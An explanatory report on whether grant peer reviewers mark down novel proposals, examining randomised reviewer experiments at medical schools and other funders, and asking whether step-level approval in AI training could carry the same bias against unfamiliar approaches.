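# Do evaluators mark down novel proposals, and would step-by-step ratings pass this on to AI systems?

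## How proposals are scored and what counts as novel

Many research funders, companies and prize contests choose which projects to support by asking experts to score each proposal, a practice scientists call peer review. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that funders award more than 95% of academic medical research money this way.

Scientists often complain that expert reviewers mark down the boldest proposals. According to *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025), few ideas about science funding are as widely accepted, yet surprisingly little evidence supports it. The complaint combines two claims, that novel work scores lower and that the lower score is a mistake. A similar question arises in artificial intelligence, because developers train AI systems partly on scores that people or other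 models give to the systems' work. If those raters share the reviewers' habits, training might amplify those habits.

### From reviews to a decision

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spends around $50 billion a year on health research, about 80% of it through competitive grants. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes its current review procedure. Each application goes to a group of scientific experts, at least three of whom write critiques and give it a preliminary score from 1 to 9 for its likely overall impact. The group then discusses roughly the better-scoring half of its applications. NIH has temporarily cut this share to 30–35% to clear a backlog from the 2025 funding lapse, according to UCSF's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices*. After the discussion, every reviewer in the group enters a final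 score, including those who wrote no critique, and NIH averages these scores.

Some NIH institutes used to compare that number with a payline, a cut-off that largely determined which applications got money. NIH (2025) stopped relying on paylines, and its staff now weigh the score together with the critiques and each institute's priorities. In August 2026 the agency proposed reporting three broad categories instead of the averages.

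Scoring details vary among other funders. Reviewers for the American Institute of Biological Sciences scored applications from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst), and the average determined funding. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* gives a success rate of 11% there for 1999 to 2006. Four Norwegian funders use a scale from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent). Because a low number is good on some scales and bad on others, "lower score" here means a worse mark. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a medical school's grant competition as a field experiment, meaning an experiment inside a real selection process with real applicants and awards. Their reviewers worked alone, without discussion, and scored proposals from 1 to 10. The proposals with the highest averages won.

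### How loosely reviewers agree

The usual measure of agreement between reviewers is the intraclass correlation, which can be read as the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications themselves rather than from who reviewed them and under what circumstances. A value of 0.75 commonly counts as good. Hesselberg and colleagues report earlier estimates for a single reviewer of 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation, 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund and 0.29 at a Norwegian funder.

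Averaging helps, and a standard formula (Spearman-Brown) gives the amount. If one reviewer's score has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ reviewers has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

With the Austrian value of 0.26, averaging three reviewers' scores gives a reliability of only 0.51, and it takes nine reviewers to pass 0.75. Across earlier estimates, reaching that level takes 6 to 15 reviewers per application, more than most panels assign. In 134,991 reviews from the four Norwegian funders, Hesselberg and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65 for the averaged scores. Individual reviewers' stable tendencies to score harshly or leniently accounted for only about 3% of the disagreement.

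Reviewers agree closely in some schemes. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among the experts, usually three to a proposal, who judged applications to a European Union research scheme, perhaps partly because most of the proposals were good. Measured agreement also depends on where the funder sets the cut-off. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. The cut-off itself explains some of that gap, because the fundable band covered a much narrower part of the scale, and the reviewers' raw scores differed more on the poor applications. Still, a funder with money for one application in nine makes its hardest choices within that narrow band.

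Disagreement of this kind is a different problem from a bias against novelty. Suppose each score equals the proposal's true value plus an error. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, averaging more reviewers' scores brings the result closer to the true value. But if every reviewer takes half a point off for unfamiliarity, the average will be half a point too low however many reviewers there are, and the reviewers may still agree closely with one another.

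### Novelty, distance, risk and feasibility

Novelty means how far a proposal departs from existing work. Boudreau and colleagues measured it as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never occurred together on an article in PubMed, a large database of life-science publications. A trained librarian assigned each proposal an average of about 12 keywords from Medical Subject Headings, a controlled vocabulary of 26,579 keywords used to index life-science articles. A proposal with $N$ keywords has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so 12 keywords make $12 \times 11 / 2 = 66$. If 9 of those pairs are new, the share is $9/66$, or 13.6%.

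The last step converts each proposal's share of new pairs to a percentile. If a proposal's share is 13.6% and that is higher than the share for 120 of 150 proposals, it sits at about the 80th percentile. This makes regression results easy to read, because a coefficient then gives the difference in score between the least and the most novel proposal in the pool. It also makes novelty relative, so the same proposal would rank lower in a pool of more novel proposals. The percentile doesn't show the size of the gaps, so two neighbours in the ranking may differ by 0.1 percentage points in their share of new pairs or by 10.

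Any such count is a crude measure of what a scientist would call a new idea. A proposal that joins two unrelated topics for no good reason counts as novel, but one that offers a new hypothesis about a much-studied pair of topics does not.

Intellectual distance is how little a reviewer's past work overlaps with the proposal. Boudreau and colleagues represented the proposal and the reviewer's publications as two lists of keywords, treated the lists as vectors, and measured the angle between them, again as a percentile. Unlike novelty, distance depends on the reviewer as well as the proposal. A routine thyroid study is distant from a heart specialist's work without being novel, and an unprecedented thyroid study may be quite close to a thyroid specialist's work.

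Risk is uncertainty about whether a project will succeed. Azoulay and Greenblatt, drawing on earlier work, separate several sources of it: the hypothesis may be wrong, the team may fail to carry out the experiments, a rival may get there first, or colleagues may receive a successful result badly. The race to make insulin with recombinant DNA in the late 1970s carried little scientific risk, because others had already worked out the basic gene-splicing techniques, but teams faced a high risk of failing in execution or losing to a rival. Early cancer immunotherapy had the opposite mix of risks. High-value projects aren't always risky. The Human Genome Project looked both very likely to succeed and very important when it began. Risk also differs from novelty, since a novel project can be safe and a familiar one risky. In Azoulay and Greenblatt's data on grant renewals, the measures of risk and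 novelty point in opposite directions.

For scoring, feasibility means whether the team could carry out its plan with the time, skills and equipment it has. It is roughly the opposite of execution risk. A perfectly feasible experiment may still be unlikely to succeed because its hypothesis is probably false.

Confusing novelty with vagueness, doubtful feasibility or a reviewer's distance from the proposal's topic leads to wrong conclusions about reviewers. If novel proposals also tend to have vaguer plans, a penalty for vagueness will look like a penalty for novelty in a simple comparison of scores. If distance and novelty affect scores in opposite directions, a study that measures only one of them may misjudge the size of its effect or miss it. A funder can deal with distance by choosing other reviewers and with doubtful feasibility by paying for a pilot, but neither step would do much about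 a dislike of new ideas.

### A penalty may or may not be a bias

A novelty penalty is a lower score for a more novel proposal when other measured features are equal. The penalty is a bias against novelty if it is larger than any real difference in expected value would justify.

Suppose two proposals match in topic, length and their authors' record, and reviewers give the conventional one 6.0 on average and the novel one 5.0. The penalty is one point. If novel proposals really are worth a point less on average, say because more of them fail, the reviewers have judged correctly. If they are worth only 0.4 points less, the remaining 0.6 is bias. If they are worth more than conventional ones, even equal scores would undervalue them, so finding no penalty would not rule out bias.

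The penalty can be estimated from score sheets, but the true difference in value between novel and other proposals is much harder to measure. Researchers abandon between a third and a half of rejected proposals, by an older estimate that Boudreau and colleagues cite, so nobody learns what those projects would have produced. Funded projects are a selected group, and even a finished one does not show plainly what it was worth, let alone what a reviewer should have expected beforehand. Outside researchers also typically cannot see NIH's unfunded applications, and the agency destroys the individual scores to protect its reviewers, as Azoulay and Greenblatt note.

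So the case for bias usually has to be indirect. Boudreau and colleagues, who argue that reviewers misjudge novel work, concede that they cannot rule out that its expected value really is lower. People can also disagree about what "value" should mean. A public agency that answers to politicians may want steady successes, while a funder seeking breakthroughs might accept a lower average in exchange for a better chance of an extraordinary result. That funder would need more than an accurate estimate of the average.

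### Three explanations and what each predicts

Nobody observes a proposal's true quality, so Boudreau and colleagues tried to learn from the pattern of scores. They sorted the possible causes of a penalty into three groups.

One explanation for low scores on novel proposals is that reviewers discount for uncertainty. A reviewer's estimate of a proposal's quality is noisier the less the reviewer knows about the subject. Noise alone scatters the scores without moving their average, but a cautious reviewer may also lower the score. On this account, reviewers discount novel proposals further because nobody can reliably estimate their odds of success until someone tries them, and people tend to avoid bets with unknown odds (ambiguity aversion).

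Reviewers' private interests could also affect scores. Reviewers may favour research close to their own, since attention and money for a field benefit everyone in it, or they may mark down close competitors. Either effect should be most visible for proposals closest to the reviewer's own work, perhaps especially those novel enough to threaten it. It should presumably also vary with how much the reviewer has at stake.

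The remaining family concerns the limits of expert judgement, which economists call "bounded rationality". Specialists notice more in a proposal than outsiders do. If its merits are plain to everyone and its flaws are subtle, what only the specialist notices will mostly be flaws, and the specialist will give it a lower score. Experts can also misunderstand an idea outside familiar ground because they interpret it using the old model. Reviewers with similar training may well make similar errors, in which case their scores drop together instead of spreading out.

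| Explanation | Average score as the reviewer's distance grows | Average score as novelty grows | Spread of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting for uncertainty | Unchanged if there is only noise; lower if reviewers are cautious | Lower | Wider where reviewers know less |
| Private interests | Lower if reviewers favour their own field; higher if they mark down rivals | Depends on whether novelty threatens the reviewer's own work | Possibly wider for the closest proposals |
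| Limits of expert judgement | Higher if specialists mainly see extra flaws | Lower if reviewers misconstrue new ideas | Need not change |

Ambiguity aversion and misjudgement both predict a lower average for novel proposals, so that average cannot be used to distinguish them. The other two columns contain the evidence that might. The distinction also affects whether a penalty is a mistake. Misconstruing an idea is always an error, but discounting it for uncertainty can be sensible for someone staking everything on a single project. A large funder holds many projects whose outcomes are mostly independent, so it can reasonably discount much less.

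### The same question about AI training

In reinforcement learning, developers let an AI system act, score what it does, and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. An outcome reward is a score for the final result, such as whether a finished program works. Step-level approval is a score for one intermediate step, based on how promising an overseer finds it before the result is known. The overseer may be a person, a group or another model. An approach is legible if the overseer can see its worth from the step alone. When the work is text, raters may also show typicality bias, a preference for familiar text over equally good unfamiliar text.

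Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a safety measure that trains an AI system on its overseer's approval of each step, so that it learns only strategies the overseer can follow. They acknowledge a possible drawback, using the example of the 37th move the Go program AlphaGo made in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and saw only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer scoring the move on sight would probably have marked it down.

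Like a grant reviewer, an overseer who approves an AI system's steps judges a plan before anyone has seen it work. A low score from a grant panel can stop one project, but in training it changes what the system tends to propose from then on. If overseers penalise novel steps, training on their approval might push AI systems toward conventional approaches whose worth is easy to see, and away from better ones whose worth is harder to see.

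## A medical school grant competition with randomly assigned reviewers

In ordinary funding rounds, funders pick reviewers to suit each proposal, and the reviewers usually know whose work they are reading. If a novel proposal gets a low mark, the reason may be the choice of reviewers or the applicant's reputation rather than the novelty. Boudreau and colleagues avoided both problems by redesigning the first stage of a real competition at an American medical school.

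The school offered seed grants, which pay for the early results a scientist needs before applying to NIH. The university's president emailed the medical school and the wider university to ask for ideas on one endocrine (hormone-related) disease. The call did not mention existing research, so applicants did not have to start from an established line of work. Each proposal had a single author, ran to about six pages, and set out a hypothesis and an approach rather than a full research plan. The twelve best would each win $2,500 and help define the topics of a second round worth $1 million. The organisers received 150 proposals, 72 of them from inside the university.

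To find reviewers, the team ranked the school's faculty by number of publications and invited 180 from the top: 60 who had published on the disease, 60 who had only co-authored with someone who had, and 60 with no link to it. The 142 who accepted had published an average of 101 papers each, about ten times as many as the applicants.

The organisers shuffled the proposals into ten blocks of 15 and gave each reviewer one block at random. The 142 reviewers produced 2,130 scores, an average of 14.2 per proposal. Reviewers did not know who wrote the proposals or who else was scoring them, and applicants did not know who the reviewers were.

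Reviewers scored each proposal from 1 (lowest) to 10 for its impact on care, patients or research. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier working paper on the same competition, gives the full wording of the question. The question was about the impact of research that "successfully followed the approaches proposed", so reviewers were supposed to assume the project would work. They also rated how likely it was that someone could carry out the proposal, and divided 100 points among their 15 proposals as if funding were limited.

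The scores averaged 5.7, with a standard deviation of 2.6. Differences between proposals accounted for 26% of the variation, and differences between reviewers for 19%.

### Specialists scored lower

Reviewers who had never published on the disease gave scores 0.37 points higher on average than those who had. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance, was 0.12. An estimate more than about twice its standard error, as this one is, is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

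On the keyword measure of intellectual distance, the reviewers most distant from a proposal scored it 1.10 points higher (standard error 0.19) than the closest reviewers did. That estimate compares different people reading the same proposal, so the difference might arise just because specialists in the disease are stricter. Boudreau and colleagues therefore also gave each reviewer a separate baseline in the regression, to compare each reviewer's scores for near proposals with the same reviewer's scores for distant ones. The difference was still 0.86 points (standard error 0.33).

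Because reviewers were randomly assigned to proposals, the authors treat this as a causal effect. The effect is linear across the whole range of distance. When they let it vary by reviewer, they estimated an average of 1.48 points and a standard deviation of 0.61, so the effect had the same direction for nearly every reviewer.

Specialists may give lower scores because they notice more or simply because they are stricter. To find out, the authors ranked all 150 proposals by the closest reviewer's score alone and compared this with the ranking by group average. Proposals moved an average of 31.8 places. Times Higher Education reported this as a fall of about 30 places for proposals in a reviewer's own field, but the figure averages moves in both directions, since the proposals in a ranking cannot all fall. For comparison, two completely unrelated rankings of 150 items differ by 50 places on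 average. A single reviewer's score is also noisy enough that a ranking based on one person would differ widely from the group's even if that person had no special insight.

The authors tried to separate insight from noise by correcting the specialists' scores for each reviewer's general strictness and for the remaining differences in distance. If noise had caused most of the disagreement, the correction should have brought the two rankings closer together. Among the better proposals it pushed them further apart, which suggests that specialists were picking up real differences that other reviewers missed. The authors had no independent measure of quality to check this against.

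The authors attribute the lower scores to flaws that only specialists notice. Such flaws would matter more if reviewers give them extra weight, and some evidence suggests that they do. *Peer review* (2022), an experiment with mock reviewers' comments, found that a proposal's risks predicted scores more strongly than its strengths did.

Closeness does not always count against an applicant. Danielle Li's 2015 study of NIH committees, as Boudreau and colleagues describe it, found that proposals citing committee members' work were more likely to win grants, and that the committees' decisions on those proposals followed a citation-based measure of quality more closely. NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss the proposals together, and either difference from the medical school competition could reverse the effect. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive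 Performance* (Franzoni, 2025) registers a trial of whether specialists judge better, which randomly assigns reviewers to a close or a loose match with a proposal's content and tests how well they predict its value.

### Highly novel proposals scored lower too

Random assignment cannot do the same work for novelty, which is the same for all fourteen or so reviewers of a proposal. A separate baseline for each proposal would therefore absorb the effect of novelty along with everything else about the proposal. The authors had to compare different proposals and hold their other features constant as best they could, using a regression of the form

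$$S_{rp} = a_r + \beta D_{rp} + \gamma N_p + \zeta X_p + \varepsilon_{rp}.$$

Here $S_{rp}$ is the score that reviewer $r$ gives proposal $p$, $a_r$ is the reviewer's baseline, $D_{rp}$ is distance, and $N_p$ is the proposal's novelty percentile, from 0 to 1. The controls $X_p$ are the proposal's topics, number of keywords, length, references and figures, whether it opened with an introduction, and its author's publications and citations. The novelty penalty is $\gamma$, and the last term is random error.

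Boudreau and colleagues estimate that the most novel proposal in the pool would score about 2.7 points below an otherwise similar proposal that was the least novel. This main estimate (−2.67, with a standard error of 0.64) leaves distance out. With distance included, the estimate is −2.80.

Few real comparisons are that extreme. Percentiles have a standard deviation of 0.29, so a proposal one standard deviation more novel than another would lose 0.29 × 2.67, or about 0.8 points. That is a lot when the proposals' average scores had a standard deviation of 1.44. If those averages roughly follow a bell curve, losing 0.8 points would move a mid-ranked proposal from about 75th place to about 105th.

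The straight-line estimate doesn't show the shape of the relationship, though. The authors also fitted a curve and, separately, divided the proposals into five equal groups by novelty. Both methods show scores rising with novelty at low levels and falling at high ones, with the most novel fifth accounting for most of the penalty.

The curve in the 2012 working paper shows this in more detail. It uses all 2,130 scores and measures novelty by the raw share of new keyword pairs, which ranged from 0 to 47% with an average of 16%. If $x$ is that share, novelty changes the predicted score by

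$$3.63x - 14.9x^2.$$

| Share of new keyword pairs | Predicted change in score compared with no new pairs |
|---|---|
| 12% | +0.2 |
| 16% (average) | +0.2 |
| 24% | 0.0 |
| 35% | −0.6 |
| 47% (highest) | −1.6 |

The curve peaks when about 12% of a proposal's keyword pairs are new ($3.63/(2 \times 14.9)$). A proposal scores lower than one with no new pairs only when more than about a quarter of its pairs are new. In the working paper, the authors describe the relationship as close to a straight line and the discount as relatively uniform, which their curve does not support. In the published article, they include the rise and fall among their main findings. They suggest that a proposal needs some novelty to make a contribution, and that reviewers misread only the largest departures from existing work.

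### How much the estimate depends on the controls

Without controls, the most novel proposal scores an estimated 0.25 points lower than the least novel one, with a standard error of 0.20, a difference that chance could easily produce. The penalty of 2.67 points appears when the regression compares proposals that match on the listed features.

Adding the controls also shrinks the sample to 689 scores, because the authors had these controls only for applicants from the host university. At 14.2 reviewers per proposal, that is about 49 proposals. The university submitted 72, which should have yielded about 1,000 scores, and the authors do not explain the gap. If these 49 resembled the whole pool, only about ten of them would be in its most novel fifth, which drives the result.

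The standard error of the −0.25 estimate is about what 2,130 scores would give, whereas 689 scores would give one nearer 0.34. The estimate therefore probably comes from the full sample. If so, the drop from −0.25 to −2.67 reflects a change in the proposals included as well as in the controls.

Boudreau and colleagues tried every combination of controls and found that adding more generally made the estimate more negative. They use this to answer the suspicion that some unmeasured weakness of novel proposals explains their low scores. If the measured features were masking part of the penalty, unmeasured ones may be masking more, and the true penalty could be larger than 2.67.

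This is a reasonable argument, but it assumes that the unmeasured features resemble the measured ones. It also assumes that the controls are separate from novelty, and the number of keywords may not be. In the 2012 analysis, more novel proposals tended to have more keywords, and each extra keyword was associated with about 0.08 more points. When the number of keywords was held constant, the penalty for having all new pairs rather than none rose from 1.53 to 2.38 points. This correction is right if extra keywords mark a more developed proposal. But a proposal may also have more keywords because it joins distant topics, and then the correction removes an advantage of novelty and makes the penalty look too large.

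Boudreau and colleagues also argue that little remains to control for, because their controls explain almost as much of the variation in scores as a separate baseline for each proposal would. This is weak reassurance with so few proposals. In one version of the 2012 analysis, they added 27 measures of the applicant's publication record and reported that their predictors captured 71% of the explainable differences between proposals. But 27 columns of random numbers would, on average, capture over half of the differences among 49 proposals.

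Some of the published coefficients also look odd. Each extra publication by the applicant is associated with a score 0.15 points lower, although reviewers did not know who the applicant was. Publications and citations are so closely correlated (0.90) that the regression can hardly separate their effects. This doesn't necessarily distort the novelty estimate, but it makes the controls harder to treat as a clean measure of quality.

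The standard error of 0.64 is probably too small. All the scores for one proposal share the same novelty value, so the 689 scores contain much less information about novelty than scores for 689 separate proposals would. The authors use standard errors that allow for some irregularities in the data but do not mention grouping the scores by proposal. If the unexplained parts of two reviewers' scores for the same proposal had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would rise to about 0.97, and the estimate would still be more than twice that. A stronger correlation could make the estimate hard to distinguish from chance.

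The working paper is better evidence of some penalty, because its main estimate uses all 150 proposals. The table puts the estimates on a common scale, using the standard deviations of the whole pool.

| Analysis | Proposals | Estimated effect of one standard deviation more novelty |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, no controls | All 150 | −0.17 points |
| 2012, reviewer baselines and number of keywords | All 150 | −0.24 |
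| 2012, the same controls | In-house only | −0.37 |
| 2012, with 27 measures of the applicant's record added | In-house only | −0.33 |
| 2016, no controls | Probably all 150 | −0.07 |
| 2016, main estimate | In-house only | −0.77 |
| 2016, with extra measures of the applicant's record | In-house only | −0.90 |

All seven estimates are negative, but they vary widely in size. In the authors' 2012 simulation, a drop of 0.24 points lowered a proposal by 4.5 percentile ranks on average, or about seven places out of 150, and eight of the top ten proposals would have lost at least one place. The published penalty is about three times as large. Some of the increase comes from restricting the sample to in-house proposals, and the rest comes from the percentile scale and the different controls. The authors do not separate the effects of those last two.

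The percentile scale probably also explains why the 2016 estimate without controls is so small. On that scale, a proposal with 47% new pairs may rank only slightly above one with 35%, yet scores fall fastest among these extreme proposals. In the 2012 analysis, which uses the raw share and so preserves the gap, the penalty is statistically significant even without controls. Reviewers in this competition probably gave lower marks to the most novel proposals, but the size of the penalty is much less certain than the published standard error suggests.

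### Testing the three explanations

Boudreau and colleagues also used the scores to test the three explanations for why reviewers marked novel proposals down: private interests, discounting for uncertainty, and the limits of expert judgement.

They found little sign that reviewers' private interests affected scores. Scores changed smoothly with the distance between a proposal and the reviewer's own work, with no sudden jump or wider spread among the closest proposals. Reviewers did not react significantly more strongly to proposals that were both close and novel. The effect of distance also did not differ significantly by the reviewer's seniority, sex or years since graduating.

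These tests are not very sensitive. The estimate for the combination of closeness and novelty is −0.38 with a standard error of 1.06, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −2.5 to +1.7. That range includes combined effects as large as the effect of distance.

One test in the working paper did find that the penalty depended on both how much a reviewer had published and how close the proposal was to the reviewer's work. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that the most published specialists were slightly easier on novel proposals near their own field, perhaps because they understood them better. But the printed coefficients imply the opposite. With 100 more publications, the penalty is about 0.3 points larger for proposals one standard deviation closer than average and about 0.6 points smaller for those one standard deviation more distant, compared with an overall penalty of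 2.2 points. Unless the table contains a misprint, the most published specialists were hardest on novel work in their own area, as one would expect if private interests influenced their scores. The published article does not include this test.

Reviewers gave higher scores to proposals far from their own field, which contradicts the simplest version of the idea that reviewers mark down proposals they are uncertain about. Random error alone can't explain the scores either, because it would have left the averages unchanged, and they changed with both a proposal's novelty and its distance from the reviewer's field.

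Scores should vary more where reviewers know less, so their spread provides a further check. Boudreau and colleagues estimated that the random scatter in scores was about 19% smaller for the most novel proposals than for the least novel. The standard error was 16 percentage points, so the data are consistent with no difference or a small increase, but not a large one. The working paper also finds no link between novelty and the range or standard deviation of each proposal's scores. This null result is more informative than the one on private interests because the estimate is fairly precise.

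Reviewers gave the novel proposals lower scores on average but disagreed about them as much as about other proposals, so they did not split into admirers and sceptics. *Choose Your Moments*, a study of how biomedical researchers would prefer to combine review scores, starts from the idea that more novel proposals are less likely to earn consistently high ratings. That idea is compatible with these results, because a lower average alone makes consistently high ratings rarer.

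The authors favour the remaining explanation, the limits of expert judgement, because it fits both findings. They reach it mainly by elimination. The evidence that reviewers misread new ideas is indirect, since nobody examined the reviewers' comments for signs of misunderstanding.

The authors also do not rule out ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds, which they acknowledge fits the novelty penalty. They ask why reviewers would discount unknown odds but not the uncertainty that comes from reading outside their field. One possible answer is that reviewers who lack expertise can assume somebody else knows the odds, whereas nobody knows the odds of an untried idea. The authors allow that ambiguity may play a special role, but they count it as another form of limited rationality, which leaves open whether reviewers misunderstood the novel proposals or understood them and avoided the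 risk.

### Whether the lower scores were mistaken

The competition cannot show what the novel proposals were worth. The authors concede that novel work may really have a lower expected value, citing Lee Fleming's 2001 work on patents, which found that unusual combinations of technologies succeeded less often but produced a disproportionate share of breakthroughs.

They answer their own concession by pointing again to the spread of scores. They argue that if reviewers had judged the novel proposals accurately, the scores would have reflected the wider range of outcomes that novel projects tend to have, but they did not. This is unconvincing because when a project's outcome depends on facts that nobody yet knows, informed reviewers can agree on its expected value even though the results may vary enormously, just as people can agree on the value of a lottery ticket.

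Feasibility could also justify the penalty for novelty, because funders have good reason to prefer projects that can be carried out. When Boudreau and colleagues added each reviewer's feasibility rating to the regression in the working paper, the penalty fell from 2.21 to 1.70, so lower perceived feasibility accounts for 23% of it. That share may be too high, since a reviewer who dislikes an idea will probably mark it down on both questions. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.69.

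The wording of the main question strengthens the case for bias. Reviewers were supposed to rate a project's impact assuming it succeeded, so a novel idea's lower chance of success did not justify a lower score. The penalty would be justified only if novel projects achieved less even when they succeeded, and Fleming's results give little reason to expect that. However, reviewers may not have followed the wording. Impact and feasibility scores were strongly correlated, which suggests that many reviewers did not keep the two questions separate. If so, their impact scores were partly estimates of the chance of success.

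The organisers had encouraged "out of the box" proposals to attract varied submissions. According to the working paper, reviewers who saw these messages would have understood that the organisers wanted new ideas. If reviewers did see them, they penalised novelty despite the encouragement. This gives some reason to doubt the authors' later suggestion that funders could correct the problem by priming or coaching reviewers.

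It is unclear how far the result applies to other funders. The reviewers were leading researchers at one medical school, and they read short statements of hypotheses without talking to one another. The authors point out that they did not study laypeople or experts from very distant fields. The short format might have hurt novel proposals by leaving applicants little room to defend an unfamiliar idea, or helped them by not requiring preliminary data.

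### Related evidence and a trial in Belgium

A Swiss study suggests that novel proposals are at a disadvantage outside this competition too. Writing in Research Professional News, Ayoubi and Pezzoni describe a bias against novelty in the Swiss National Science Foundation's Sinergia scheme. They say they have not shown whether the panels' decisions were justified, so in this report's terms their evidence supports a novelty penalty rather than a bias. The foundation has since told applicants and reviewers more explicitly that it wants novelty. Ayoubi and Pezzoni also suggest adding reviewers from other disciplines, because experts in the home field are good at spotting flaws, while outsiders may notice benefits the experts overlook. The medical school's specialists appeared to behave much like these home-field experts.

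*Bias in Grant Peer Review* (Bento, 2025), a newer field experiment registered from KU Leuven in Belgium, tests whether the standard review form conceals reviewers' aversion to risk. It covers 133 proposals with four reviewers each, or 532 reviews. Three of the four use the standard form, rating the proposal on four criteria and giving an overall grade. The fourth must list the project's possible outcomes, rate the value of each from 0 to 10 and estimate its likelihood before filling in the standard form.

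Multiplying each outcome's value by its likelihood and adding the results gives the project's expected value. If a reviewer sees a 20% chance of an outcome worth 9 and a 50% chance of one worth 4, the total is 0.2 × 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.8. The investigators plan to rank the proposals by these totals and, separately, by the average recommendation on the standard form. They will then compare which proposals would win funding under each ranking. A risky project that could be very valuable might do better under the new method.

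The comparison has some weaknesses. The last reviewer to enter the trial for each proposal gets the new form, so the forms are not randomly assigned, and late entrants may differ from early ones. The ranking by expected value will also be noisier than the standard ranking because it uses one reviewer per proposal instead of three. Finally, reviewers who list more outcomes may produce higher totals.

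The registry entry, last updated on 6 October 2025, lists no results. The registered plan includes no measure of novelty, so even a clear finding of risk aversion would not show whether reviewers mark down novel work. To test that, the investigators would also have to measure the novelty of the 133 proposals, for example by their keyword pairs, and check whether the more novel ones rank higher under the new form.

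## Reviewers who see each other's scores, and ways of combining scores

The reviewers in the medical school competition scored alone, but many funders let reviewers hear one another before giving final scores. This may correct individual mistakes, but it may also let one reviewer's objections lower everyone's scores. The funder's rule for combining scores into a decision can also help or hurt a proposal that reviewers disagree about.

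### Showing reviewers invented scores

*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports field experiments in two grant competitions at a large American medical school. Across the two, 369 reviewers from seven universities judged 97 projects, for a total of 761 reviewer-proposal pairs. The school awarded more than $250,000. The 2017 competition invited short descriptions of health problems that computation might help solve, and offered twelve prizes of $500 or $1,000. The 2018 competition, on the microbes that live in the human body, offered five grants of up to $50,000.

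Reviewers worked online and did not know who the applicants or the other reviewers were. Each gave a proposal an overall score, from 1 (worst) to 8 in 2017 and from 1 to 9 in 2018. Most then saw a range, such as 2–5, which the researchers had made up but presented as other reviewers' scores, and could revise their own score. In 2017 the range lay slightly above or below the reviewer's own score, at random where the scale left room for both. In 2018 it was 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, regardless of the reviewer's own score. A control group of 37 reviewers saw only their own scores again, and none made any changes.

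Reviewers who saw lower scores than their own cut theirs by 0.76 points on average, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45, compared with reviewers whose own score fell inside the range they saw. Lane and colleagues call the stronger response to lower scores a negativity bias.

These two groups are not quite comparable, because reviewers can't see a range above their own score if they gave a 9, or below it if they gave a 1. In the 2018 competition, reviewers saw a lower range after 84 reviews with scores of 7 to 9, but a higher range after only 26 reviews with scores of 1 to 3. Very generous reviewers may also have more reason to doubt their scores. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with only middle scores, whose reviewers could have seen either kind of range.

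| Reviews compared | Change after seeing lower scores | Change after seeing higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| All 723 | −0.76 | +0.45 |
| 430 with middle scores | −0.63 | +0.56 |
| The same 430, comparing reviewers who gave the same original score | −0.66 | +0.50 |
| 305 with middle scores, also comparing each reviewer with himself or herself | −0.91 | +0.51 |

Criticism moves scores more than praise does in every row. But in the simplest comparison of middle scores, the gap is less than 0.1 points, smaller than its standard error. None of the three gaps among middle scores is clearly distinguishable from zero, judging by the published standard errors. The experiments leave little doubt that reviewers move towards other people's scores. The evidence that they move further down than up is strong in the full sample but only suggestive in the cleaner sample of middle scores.

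### Looking for weaknesses

In the 2018 competition, reviewers also had to explain why they had or hadn't changed their scores, and the researchers sorted 286 of these explanations by topic. After seeing lower scores, 85% of reviewers wrote about the proposal's merits on criteria such as impact, methods or feasibility, compared with 74% after higher scores and 62% after matching scores. The other comments were mostly about matters like reviewers' confidence in their own judgement, and averaged 13 words, compared with 32 for comments about the proposal's merits.

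One reviewer gave a proposal a 5, saw a range of 1–3 from other reviewers and dropped to a 3, explaining that the applicants had not said how they would deal with a factor that could distort the results, and that the clinical impact would be minimal. Lane and colleagues conclude that low scores from others prompt reviewers to look for weaknesses they had missed. That may be so, but reviewers who must explain a lowered score will naturally mention a flaw, so we can't tell from the comments whether the flaw prompted the change or only justified it afterwards.

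To estimate the effect on real decisions, the researchers selected 160 reviews in which the invented range happened to include the other reviewers' actual average score. Reviewers lowered 40 of these scores, raised 14 and left 106 unchanged. Ranking the proposals by the revised scores would have replaced four of the top ten in the 2017 competition and two of the top five in 2018. But these rankings use only about two reviews per proposal, so a single revision could move a proposal a long way. Fewer winners would probably change with the seven to nine reviews that proposals actually received on average.

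### Whether novel proposals lose more

Lane and colleagues suggest that sharing scores favours conservative projects, meaning those with few weaknesses, over projects with the best balance of strengths and weaknesses. They did not test whether sharing scores hurts novel proposals more than others, measure the projects' risk, or follow their results.

Sharing scores changes a ranking only if some proposals lose more points than others. Reviewers who already agree have little to revise, so the loss falls mainly on proposals that reviewers disagree about. When one reviewer scores a proposal higher than the other, the full-sample figures imply that their average falls by about 0.15 points, since (−0.76 + 0.45)/2 = −0.155. With the middle scores, it falls by only 0.03. In the medical school competition, reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others, so sharing scores would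 probably not have added much to the novelty penalty there.

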